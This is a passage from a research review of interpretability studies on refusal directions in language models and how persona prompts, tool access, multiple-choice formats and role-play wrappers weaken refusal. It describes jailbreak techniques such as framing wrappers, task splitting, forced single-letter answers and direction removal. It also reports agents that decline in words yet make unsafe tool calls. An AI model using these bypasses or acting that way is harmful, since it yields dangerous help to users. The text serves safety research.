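In the experience of Marks and colleagues, however, post-trained models usually continue text outside chat much as base models do. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, the model didn't write a poem. It treated the sentence as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code and notes, and filled in the file's technical details.

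They take this as evidence against the strong "shoggoth" view, since one might expect a network with its own goals to show them outside chat too. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a request for a cat poem gives a safety mechanism nothing to act on, and even a model-wide mechanism would leave the text unchanged. A better comparison would include the base model's continuations of many harmful and harmless documents.

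### Features found only in the chat model

To see what post-training adds inside a model, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their paper is the source of the figure of under 1% that Marks and colleagues cite for features specific to post-trained models. They used a *crosscoder*, a network related to the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for both models. Each feature has two vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector has almost no length, the feature appears to be useful only in the chat model.

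The original form of this method exaggerated the difference. Its training penalised the length of the vectors, which could shrink the base model's vector to zero even when a weaker version of the feature was present. The method could also miss a concept that the base model represented with a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features, and most of the remaining chat-only features passed checks for both errors.

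Several of these related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to a prejudiced remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others responded when the user said something false or asked about the model's own experiences.

A small share of features can still have a large effect. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the 1,588 features most specific to chat, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. This removed about half the difference between the two models' predictions for the first few words of a reply. The next 1,588 features removed only 6%.

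About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. That fits the per-character view better than the model-wide one, because those tokens mark whose turn it is and plain documents don't contain them. Features that depend on them are unlikely to explain why Claude dropped the subject of anthrax. But the other 60% could be active in plain documents, and the study focused on the middle layers of small models.

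Minder and colleagues also can't tell from the comparison whether post-training created a feature or whether the feature already existed and now responds to different text. A chat-only refusal feature could therefore predate post-training.

### Refusal before post-training

Base models refuse some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B before any safety training. They then searched each model for a *refusal circuit*, a small set of components that could produce refusals by itself.

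The search gave each neuron in the MLP layers an on-off switch, without changing the model's weights. It adjusted the switches to find a small set of neurons that produced refusals while the rest produced compliant answers. The final circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. Each model refused every harmful request in a new dataset when only the circuit's neurons were on, and none when only the other neurons were on. On another benchmark, switching off the circuits raised compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%, much more than switching off the same number of random neurons did.

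These results show that a base model contains the parts needed for refusal, but the search may also have created some of the behaviour, because choosing which neurons to switch off is itself a kind of training. The perfect refusal score was measured only on harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored just as well. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the resulting circuits shared only 26% of their components. If the search were uncovering one fixed mechanism, the circuits should have overlapped more.

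Yu and colleagues also tracked the circuit through safety training in Llama 3 8B, starting each search from the previous result. The circuit changed gradually, with neighbouring circuits overlapping by 98% at first and by 78% after 20 saved copies of the model. They then restricted safety training to the neurons in the base model's circuit. Across three models, this reduced harmful answers more than ordinary safety training did, and it worked better than training a random set of neurons of the same size. This is a practical reason to think safety training can strengthen something the model already has.

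Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found evidence that seems to suggest the opposite. They computed refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, and the two directions had very low cosine similarity. They also extracted a direction from a separate model trained from the same base with only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how each direction affected the finished chat model.

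| Direction's source | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98 | 0 |
| The chat model itself | 1 | 100 |
| The separately fine-tuned model | 36 | 98 |
| The base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes it. Their method can detect an inherited direction when there is one, because a direction for whether a statement is true stayed nearly the same through post-training and worked in both models.

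But the base model's direction had little effect even in the base model, where removing it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. It may be a poor estimate, like Ivanova's Bashkir direction, and a poor estimate would fail to transfer even if the mechanism were the same. The direction also did work in the separately fine-tuned model, where adding it led to refusals of 85% of harmless requests.

Refusal directions transfer more successfully from chat models to base models than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in its base model. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat model's direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, and they suggest that safety training repurposes it. If so, the base model can distinguish harmful requests along this direction but uses the distinction only weakly,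 and safety training makes it a reliable trigger for refusal. This would reconcile much of the evidence. How much of the mechanism comes from the base model and how much is new probably varies between models.

A mechanism inherited from pre-training can still depend on character, though. In the forum thread *base llms refuse too*, one reader says that assistants often refuse instructions, so a base model should predict refusals from one. Another expects it to predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman". Someone also tried a system prompt describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, and the model then refused every harmful request, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task. If these readers are right, refusal was already a character trait before post-training.

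According to the same discussion, "base" may be the wrong name for these models, because developers filter pre-training data and sometimes add text written by earlier chat models. Some of the refusals may therefore come from another model's safety training.

### Four explanations and a villain

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the coin flip and the abandoned document. Persona leakage might carry the Assistant's traits into everything the model writes. The model might predict a story in which events generally go as the Assistant would like. Or the network itself might have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. The content filter they mention elsewhere is a fourth possibility. They don't apply these ideas to fictional villains, but each leads to a fairly specific prediction.

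| Explanation | The coin flip | A villain's lines in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking traits | The user's words take on the Assistant's preferences | He becomes gentler or more hesitant, and may refuse in his own voice |
| Content filter | Not explained | He can be as cruel as the plot requires, but gives no usable instructions |
| A story that favours the Assistant | The model predicts a conversation that turns out well | He stays wicked, but his plan fails or the scene ends before the details |
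| The model's own preferences | The model chooses the outcome it prefers | He can sound wicked, but the model avoids real harm whichever character is speaking |

The filter can't explain the coin flip because neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful content. It could still explain the anthrax document, so the two results may have different causes.

All four explanations allow for a villain who won't describe how to make a poison, so researchers would learn little from that refusal alone and would need to look at the rest of his lines. If he also becomes kinder in scenes with no dangerous information, that supports the leaking-traits explanation. If he stays menacing and withholds only the recipe, that is better evidence for a filter or for preferences held by the model. Jailbreaks show that the safeguards on these other characters are incomplete, since persona prompts made most responses harmful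 in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

Nguyen treats leaking traits and a change in the underlying predictor as the two main readings of the coin flip results, and says that the data don't distinguish between them. One proposed test is to train models to have different characters and see whether the bias in the user's turn follows the character. The models trained on bad advice are partial evidence that it does, because changing the Assistant changed the coin flip results. But that training could have altered the whole model, not just the Assistant.

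Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to villain role-play in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks and used the choices to give every task a score. They found a direction in the activations that predicted these scores. When the model was the Assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher on average along this direction than harmful ones, but under an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. A separate model given only the text of the conversation didn't show this reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

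The Assistant's direction also influenced what other personas chose. Across six personas, adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended replies, adding the direction could make the evil persona more evil, whereas a direction that simply represented the Assistant's values should make it less evil.

This is evidence against a fixed set of preferences underneath every character, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one. Their result is closer to a partly shared mechanism that each persona uses differently. The Assistant's direction predicted the evil persona's task scores with a correlation of 0.24. That direction represents task preferences and was found by a different method from the refusal direction. A villain could therefore rank his options with the same mechanism as the Assistant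 but have a separate mechanism for refusing, or no such mechanism at all.

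## Whether the direction still works when the format changes

A simpler test than role-play keeps the Assistant as the speaker and changes only the form of its answer. Suppose a model refuses in chat to help someone get a stranger's medical records. If refusal works the same way throughout the model, the model should also refuse to retrieve those records when it has a tool that can. The per-character hypothesis predicts the same, because the Assistant is still answering. But refusal often weakens when the format changes, which is a problem for the simplest version of either view.

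### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

An *agent* is a model that can act through software. It receives a list of tools with the user's message and can reply with a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in its settings. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out with a tool.

The 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and half were harmful. Each request came in three matched versions: an ordinary chat message, a normal prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools that also pressured the model to comply. The tools could place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade, among other things. Twenty fixed rules classified a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected health information or left out a required approval. These rules flagged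 only 1.4–3.4% of the benign runs with tools.

The main measure is *conditioned divergence*:

$$\frac{\text{harmful requests that the model refused in chat but that led to an unsafe call}}{\text{harmful requests that the model refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and a normal prompt, it made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. Across the five models, conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 52%. The measure leaves out requests that a model answered in chat, so a model can't score badly just because it seldom refuses.

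But a model can score well just because it seldom uses tools. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Pressure in the prompt made a fairly small difference, raising divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped more, lowering divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

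Sometimes a model refused and acted in the same turn. A user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this and that doing so would violate privacy, but the log shows it also called the retrieval tool with protected information included.

The comparison between chat and tools is imperfect because only the tool prompts named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the format. Some chat refusals may also reflect inability, since a model without tools can't retrieve a student's records. Giving it a tool would then remove its reason for refusing without affecting its safety mechanism. Gupta and colleagues counted any reply that declined the request as a refusal, so their divergence figures may include some of these cases.

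Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similar split with a simpler task. They gave seven open models a web address, a tool that fetches the page, and one of 296 harmful requests. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their tool calls. Fetching a page is less serious than changing a grade, and a model could reasonably read a page before deciding whether to help. But on average across the models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a call were harmful.

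### What happens to the direction when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts and measured the activation along it at the last token before the reply. With tools present, the average activation on harmful requests fell in four of the five models and barely changed in the fifth, Llama 3.1 70B.

When recomputed from the tool prompts, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.80 with the chat direction in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. These models seem to use much the same direction in both formats but activate it less when they have tools. The similarity was only 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama, so measuring along the chat direction in those two models may miss much of what separates harmful from benign requests in the tool format.

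Lower activation also predicted unsafe calls. The researchers measured this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random run with an unsafe call has lower activation than a random run without one. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

The researchers tested whether the lower activation causes the unsafe calls by raising it to its value on the matching chat prompt and counting how many unsafe calls disappeared.

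| Model | Conditioned divergence (%) | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed (%) | Reversed because the model made no call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52 | 0.81 | 24 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 0.76 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 0.86 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 0.79 | 90 | 87 |
| Command R 7B | 10 | 0.77 | 34 | 29 |

The results for Gemma and Command R are based on fewer than 40 unsafe calls each. Llama's low figure isn't surprising, because its activation had hardly fallen, so there was little to restore.

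Most of the reversals happened because the model stopped calling a tool rather than made a safer call. When the edited models did call one, 80–96% of the calls were still unsafe. So the direction seems to affect whether the model acts but to have little effect on how safely it acts. This may also explain much of the AUC. Most tool calls in response to harmful requests were unsafe to begin with, so a signal that only predicted whether a model would call a tool would predict unsafe calls fairly well.

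Pushing the activation further along the direction made the models call tools less often for benign requests as well as harmful ones. In Mistral, a small push reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without affecting benign calls. A push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of benign calls.

Nawal and colleagues computed their refusal direction without the tool and excluded refusals that were about ability, which avoids one of the problems above. Adding this direction reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with adding a random direction of the same strength. The other three models gave no usable result, because the random direction pushed their call rates to an extreme or they hardly called the tool even without it.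 In some models, a direction computed only from written refusals strongly affects actions, but the opposite result in Qwen2.5 means one can't assume this for a new model.

### Why removing the direction sometimes increased refusal

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the original removal and addition tests in ordinary chat, and their results only partly matched the originals. The table also shows how much the removal changed the models' predictions on harmless prompts, measured by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the difference between them increases.

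| Model | Disturbance on harmless prompts (KL) | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal (%) | Benign requests refused after addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 0.04 | 68 → 33 | 41, with half of all outputs garbled |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 49 → 33 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 71 → 59 | 24 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.59 | 78 → 94 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.34 | 66 → 100 | 1 |

Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Either the original claim fails for these models or Gupta and colleagues picked the wrong vectors.

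The way Gupta and colleagues chose their vectors is a good reason to distrust the vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose each direction by its effect on refusal, excluded the last fifth of the layers, and rejected any direction whose removal gave a KL divergence of 0.1 or more. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the difference between the average harmful and benign activations was largest, searching from 35% to 85% of the way through the model. Activations usually grow with depth, so this rule favours late layers. All five choices fell between 81% and 84%, in the last fifth that Arditi and colleagues excluded.

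Only Command R's direction met the KL limit, and removing it reduced refusals the most. Across all five models, the more a removal disturbed the model's output on harmless prompts, the less it reduced refusals. Removing Gemma's direction in its original form produced garbled text, so the 100% figure comes from a corrected version.

Removing a direction can easily increase refusals if activations are offset from zero along it. Suppose harmful requests average −1 along the direction and harmless ones average −4. The difference in means still points towards the harmful side, but removing the direction sets both to 0, which is further towards that side than −1, so the model could refuse more. The corrected version was meant to deal with such offsets by first taking out whatever the direction shared with the average activation. Refusals still rose, to 95% in Qwen and 100% in Gemma. This counts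 against the offset explanation, although the researchers removed the direction at every layer and the offset could differ between layers.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tests the same Qwen3 14B model more directly, using a direction chosen by its effect, at layer 25 instead of layer 33. Removing this direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. Although the two studies used different requests, the model clearly has a direction that can both suppress and induce refusal. The strange result for Qwen is therefore stronger evidence about the selection method than about the original claim.

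The result for Gemma is less clear. None of the 32 Gemma layers or 17 Mistral layers that Gupta and colleagues considered met the KL limit. However, they looked at only one token and skipped the first third of each model, while the original search covered several tokens and included the early layers. A wider search might find a direction that works.

Strengthening a poorly chosen direction late in the model, after most of the computation has finished, may reverse fewer unsafe tool calls than strengthening a better one earlier. The 13–90% range in the tool results is therefore specific to this edit, and a better direction might do more.

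The direction does seem to have less effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering such models at the template tokens, while keeping their written reasoning fixed, reversed at most 43% of refusals, far fewer than in standard chat models. If the reasoning already contains a decision to refuse, the model can still pick that up from the text despite the changed activations at the template. That can't be the full explanation, because steering still worked less well than usual when the experimenters deleted the reasoning. Editing only a few tokens may explain part of the remaining gap.

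### Answering with a single letter

Like tool calls, multiple-choice questions weaken refusal, although they change only how much a model writes and not what it does. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question twice, once with its four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, and once as an open question.

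The models almost never refused a question in multiple-choice form, even if they refused it most of the time in open form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the others, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they didn't refuse.

The options themselves had little effect. Given a question with its options but no instruction about answer format, Llama still assigned a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the word that opens nearly all of its refusals. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without restricting the reply to a letter, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

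Some of this drop is trivial, because a model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I". But the activations also changed, well before the model selected a word. At layer 11 of Llama's 32 layers, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored 0.035–0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen, where it was based on only 67 questions.

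Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this in Llama, they switched off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal didn't return.

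This supports some competition in Llama, but the competition explains only a small part of the effect, since the refusal probability stayed far below the 0.5 that the model gave without the letter instruction. It also can't explain the weaker activation. The heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, and the activation along the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, so something earlier must have reduced it. The study reports that removing the direction from multiple-choice prompts barely changes the letter probabilities, but it doesn't report whether adding the direction brings refusal back, which would be the more useful test.

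The different response may also be appropriate, because a single letter helps a would-be attacker much less than a written explanation does. If Llama treats the request as less harmful for that reason, its assessment of harm has changed, and the connection from that assessment to refusal could be working normally.

### The tokens just before the reply

Zhao and colleagues found that models depend on the template tokens to form a refusal, which might be one reason format matters so much. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the same dependence in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families.

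The researchers first compared where the models' attention heads attended on harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, many heads shifted attention from the request to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B normally attended to a noun in the request, such as "tea", but switched to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

They then tested which part of the prompt the models relied on by replacing the information that attention heads read from one region with the corresponding information from a harmless prompt. Replacing it for the template tokens moved the models strongly towards complying, even when only a few heads were changed. Replacing it for the request itself usually had much less effect, although the request contains the harmful content. So when the model is about to reply, it relies mostly on a summary it has already formed at the template tokens.

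Measurements in Llama 3 8B suggest that jailbreaks interfere with this summary. The signal of harm at the last template tokens started low and rose sharply in the middle layers when an attack failed, but rose only slightly when one succeeded.

Instructions about the reply's format could easily affect a summary formed just before the reply, which would fit the results for tools and single letters. No one has tested that link directly. Leong and colleagues used ordinary requests, and their models answered in prose.

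The importance of the word "assistant" doesn't show whether refusal is specific to the Assistant character, because the template contains the same word when the model plays a pirate.

The dependence on the template is avoidable. Leong and colleagues monitored the signal of harm while the model wrote its reply and strengthened that signal whenever it crossed a threshold. For one type of automated attack, this lowered the success rate from 94% to 12% in Gemma 2 9B and from 57% to 16% in Llama 3 8B. The same direction can therefore help a model refuse after it has started to answer, if something activates the direction at that point.

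### Working roles in a research pipeline

Some agents also give a model different jobs. WebThinker, for example, is a system that plans a research project, searches the web and writes a report. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, found that QwQ-32B, the model inside WebThinker, answered 7% of a set of harmful questions when asked directly and 49% when it ran as part of the system.

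To find out why, the researchers tested the model in five roles, including planner, web explorer and writing assistant. Adding a role description to a harmful question raised the compliance rate modestly, from about 10% to between 13% and 22%. Giving the model a task that the role would perform in the project raised it to between 51% and 76%.

The second comparison changes the request as well as the role. The researchers derived the tasks from the harmful questions, and a task such as finding background material can look harmless by itself. Most of the increase may therefore come from splitting up the request. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, which can miss some.

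Chen and colleagues trained two classifiers on the model's activations, one to detect refusal and one to detect harmful content. Adding a role description moved the activations slightly away from refusal, and assigning a task moved them much further, which matches the model's behaviour. As the project went on, the web explorer's activations looked neutral. The writing assistant's looked clearly harmful, since by then all the material was in one place, but the assistant still didn't refuse.

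Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the harm but its role kept it from refusing. That could be true, but their harm classifier isn't good evidence for it. Its "harmful" training examples included harmful questions with helpful answers, and its "harmless" ones included harmful questions a model had refused. The classifier therefore partly detects compliance, and will tend to find "harm without refusal" whenever a model complies with a harmful request. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues read at the end of the request would be a cleaner measure.

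### Which step the format changes

A model that stops refusing in a new format might have failed to detect the harm, failed to activate the refusal direction, or activated it without the usual effect on its behaviour.

Models still recognise harmful requests to some extent when deciding whether to call a tool. When Nawal and colleagues asked their models to summarise a page, the models fetched it 95–100% of the time. When the request was to use the page for something harmful, every model fetched it less often, at rates between 8% and 90%. Rewording a request so that it no longer asked for anything harmful changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. So what the user wants does affect the decision to call a tool, although these rewordings also changed the vocabulary and sometimes made the request sound unnatural.

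However, a model can evidently understand a harmful request without responding to the harm as it normally would. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, rewrote prompts in an artificial but reversible form that keeps their meaning. With examples of the new form in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well as usual on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 43%. These behavioural results don't show whether the model still represented the requests as harmful.

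The evidence better supports weaker activation of the direction. Activation fell in four of five models when tools were present, and in Llama when the answer had to be a letter. The direction itself stayed largely the same in three of the tool-using models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in languages where models refuse less.

The direction also seems to affect behaviour less, but only for tool calls. A model that writes a refusal but still makes the call has evidently produced a refusal signal that didn't stop the action. The signal may have come too late, since Nawal and colleagues describe the written refusal as coming after the call. Training can strengthen the connection between the signal and the action in some models. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 written refusals, with no tool calls in the data. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 61 percentage points in the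 three models that kept using the tool normally. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use, so their results are hard to interpret.

The Assistant was still the speaker in the tool and multiple-choice experiments, so a change of character can't have weakened refusal there. The results best fit a gated mechanism in which the form of the answer helps control the gate. This complicates the study of role-play, because a role-play wrapper usually includes instructions about how to respond. If a model refuses less as a villain, some of the difference may come from those instructions.

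## Whether the direction governs refusals inside role-play

A role-play prompt usually changes the speaker, the situation and the expected form of the answer all at once. Chowdhury and colleagues, in probably the most direct study so far of how such prompts affect the refusal signal, also tested each of these changes separately. They showed that pushing a model along the refusal direction can make it refuse in the middle of a role-play, but not that a model which already refuses in a role does so through that direction.

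### The signal at the request and at the start of the reply

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 400 from the HarmBench benchmark. Each request had a benign counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. The models received every request both plain and inside each of four wrappers, which presented it as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The models refused 41–99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but on average 0–10% of the wrapped ones.

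The researchers kept only the requests that a model refused when asked plainly, and split them by whether it still refused them inside the role-play wrapper. For each group, they subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones, once with the wrapper and once without. They then computed the score ρ from the toy villain example, which measures how much of the usual contrast remains in role-play.

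They did this at the request tokens and again at the assistant-start tokens. The table gives the AdvBench scores, averaged over the wrappers and the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | At the request, refusal reversed | At the assistant-start tokens, refusal reversed | At the assistant-start tokens, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
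| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No such cases |

Most of the contrast remained at the request. Scores there were similar whether the model still refused (0.74 to 0.83) or role-play reversed the refusal, so they do little to predict which requests will get through. At the assistant-start tokens, the score was two to three times as high when the model still refused. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. In the three models that kept some refusals there, scores at the request were 0.79–0.85. At the assistant-start tokens, they were 0.17–0.25 when role-play reversed the refusal and 0.35–0.40 when it didn't.

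This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It also fits the gated hypothesis, which predicts that when a character goes along with a request, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, but the distinction has faded by the time the model starts to reply. The same pattern appeared when Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning first, and when Chowdhury and colleagues replaced their own wrappers with automatically generated role-play prompts.

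There are several reasons to be careful with these scores. One is that some of the contrast at the request survives simply because these models process text from left to right. The persona and the scenario, which start before the request, can affect the activations at its tokens, but instructions placed after it can't.

The score also measures the gap between two averages, so it falls if the harmful average drops or the benign average rises. In the toy model, plain harmful requests average 4 on the first coordinate and benign ones average 1. Role-play could shrink that gap from 3 to 0.6, making ρ 0.2, either by lowering the harmful average to 1.6 or by raising the benign average to 3.4. The models refused at most about 2% of the wrapped benign requests, so a rise in the benign average is unlikely to be the main explanation. But the wrappers clearly affected how the models handled benign requests.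 When Llama received them with the scenario and instructions of the security exercise, a language-model judge found useful help in only 14% of its replies and harmful content in 31%. Some of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from benign requests that no longer looked benign.

In the Llama and Qwen tests, the plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, so the wrapper wasn't the only difference between them. Gemma's format doesn't allow a system message, yet its scores followed the same pattern, so the message can't fully explain the pattern.

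The split into groups is also imprecise. For three of the models, it relied on a search for stock phrases, which counted 53% of Gemma's replies to the plain AdvBench requests as refusals. A language-model judge counted 99% in a separate set of replies to about half of those requests. The phrase search probably missed many of Gemma's refusals, and it could have missed some in role-play too. There were also few refusals left to study. Llama, for example, refused 4 AdvBench requests with the academic wrapper and 64 with the historical one. The gap between kept and reversed refusals remained when the researchers repeated the comparison without the smallest groups.

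### Whether the signal weakens or turns

Where role-play reversed refusals on AdvBench, the score ρ fell both because the contrast shrank and because it turned away from its usual direction. At the assistant-start tokens, the contrast had only 17–29% of its usual length and a cosine similarity of 0.29–0.53 with the usual direction. At the request, it kept 88–99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81–0.83.

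The model-wide and gated hypotheses both predict a high cosine similarity under a new persona. Values of 0.29–0.53 aren't high, but they are far above chance, and a refusal signal that weakens without changing direction can lower the cosine. Suppose the usual contrast in the toy model is (3, 1), where the first number controls refusal and the second reflects some other difference between harmful and benign requests. If role-play cuts the first number to 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged, the contrast becomes (0.3, 1), which is a third of its former length and has a cosine of 0.58 with the original.

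The contrast's length also distinguished kept from reversed refusals more consistently than its cosine did. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that had both kinds, the contrast had shrunk more for reversed refusals, while the cosine was lower for them in only 13. A shared signal that weakens therefore explains these results better than a separate signal for each role, though the measurements don't exclude some change in direction.

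### Putting the signal back

To find out whether the lost contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues restored it. If **r** is the usual contrast and **d** is the contrast in role-play, their *repair* edits the assistant-start tokens of a wrapped harmful prompt at one layer:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{d})$$

Because **d** is so short, **r** − **d** points almost the same way as **r**. The late-layer figures for Llama imply a cosine of about 0.96 between the two vectors. The repair therefore amounts to adding the refusal direction during role-play, with $\alpha$ setting the strength.

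The researchers applied the repair to requests that each model had refused when asked plainly but not inside a role-play wrapper. With the best settings, Llama refused all of them again, in every wrapper and on both benchmarks. Gemma refused 76–100% and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%, depending on the wrapper and benchmark. Qwen3 was inconsistent. On AdvBench, the repair restored nearly all of its refusals in the security and historical wrappers but almost none in the military one.

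These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the edit on the same requests they had used to compute it. Both choices inflate the figures. The best strengths were also mostly between 1.5 and 3, so the edit usually added more than role-play had taken away. The researchers compared the edited replies with unedited ones, so some other large change to the activations might also have caused refusals. Even so, selection alone can't explain a change from no refusals to 100% across four wrappers, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding such a direction causes refusal outside role-play.

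The researchers also tried to remove the direction, but only from plain requests. This stopped 89–97% of refusals in Llama and Qwen2.5, and 56–76% in Gemma. In Qwen3, refusals on AdvBench fell by at most 6 percentage points. The best settings in the first three models reversed the sign of the component along the direction instead of just removing it. This may have been necessary because the edit affected only one layer and a few tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reported much larger effects from a direction in the same Qwen3 model, so the small effect here probably comes more from the edit than from the model.

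### Persona, scenario and instructions

To separate the effects of the persona, the scenario and the instructions, Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations on 457 pairs of requests. This time they kept the system-message settings the same throughout. The table averages the results for harmful requests over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

| Text around the request | Refused (%) | Answered harmfully (%) |
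|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 13.9 |
| Persona | 73.3 | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 64.0 | 19.3 |
| Instructions | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6 | 50.5 |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3 | 50.9 |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| All three | 4.4 | 80.2 |

The persona alone lowered the refusal rate by only about 5 percentage points, while the scenario and instructions together lowered it by 54 points without a persona. Much of the apparent effect of playing a character therefore comes from other parts of the prompt, as the results with tools and multiple-choice questions suggested it might.

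Adding the persona to the scenario and instructions cut refusals from 24% to 4%. Harmful answers also appeared to increase, but this is less certain because the judge marked about a sixth of the replies in the full four-model data as uncertain. If every uncertain label were wrong in the way least favourable to this finding, the persona could have reduced harmful answers.

The personas are an analyst, an officer, a security tester and a historian of security. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles and found that roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the same end as the Assistant, so these four may be close to it too. Playing a villain in a novel would move the model much further from the Assistant. None of the wrappers involves that kind of fiction, so the small effect of the persona here may be weak evidence about characters who would happily do harm.

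The researchers also computed the average change that each part of the wrapper made to the activations at the assistant-start tokens, and then reversed it. They tested these edits on 258 pairs that they hadn't used to compute the change, although their earlier analyses had used at least 230 of them. In prompts with instructions but no persona, reversing the scenario's effect lowered the rate of harmful answers by between 13 percentage points (Qwen3) and 72 (Gemma). Reversing the persona's effect in the full wrapper raised the refusal rate by 21 points in Gemma but by less than 5 in the other models. The persona often had little effect to reverse, because the scenario and instructions had already produced harmful answers to most of these requests.

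Reversing the scenario's effect also raised the refusal rate on benign requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edit therefore restored refusal in general more than the models' ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

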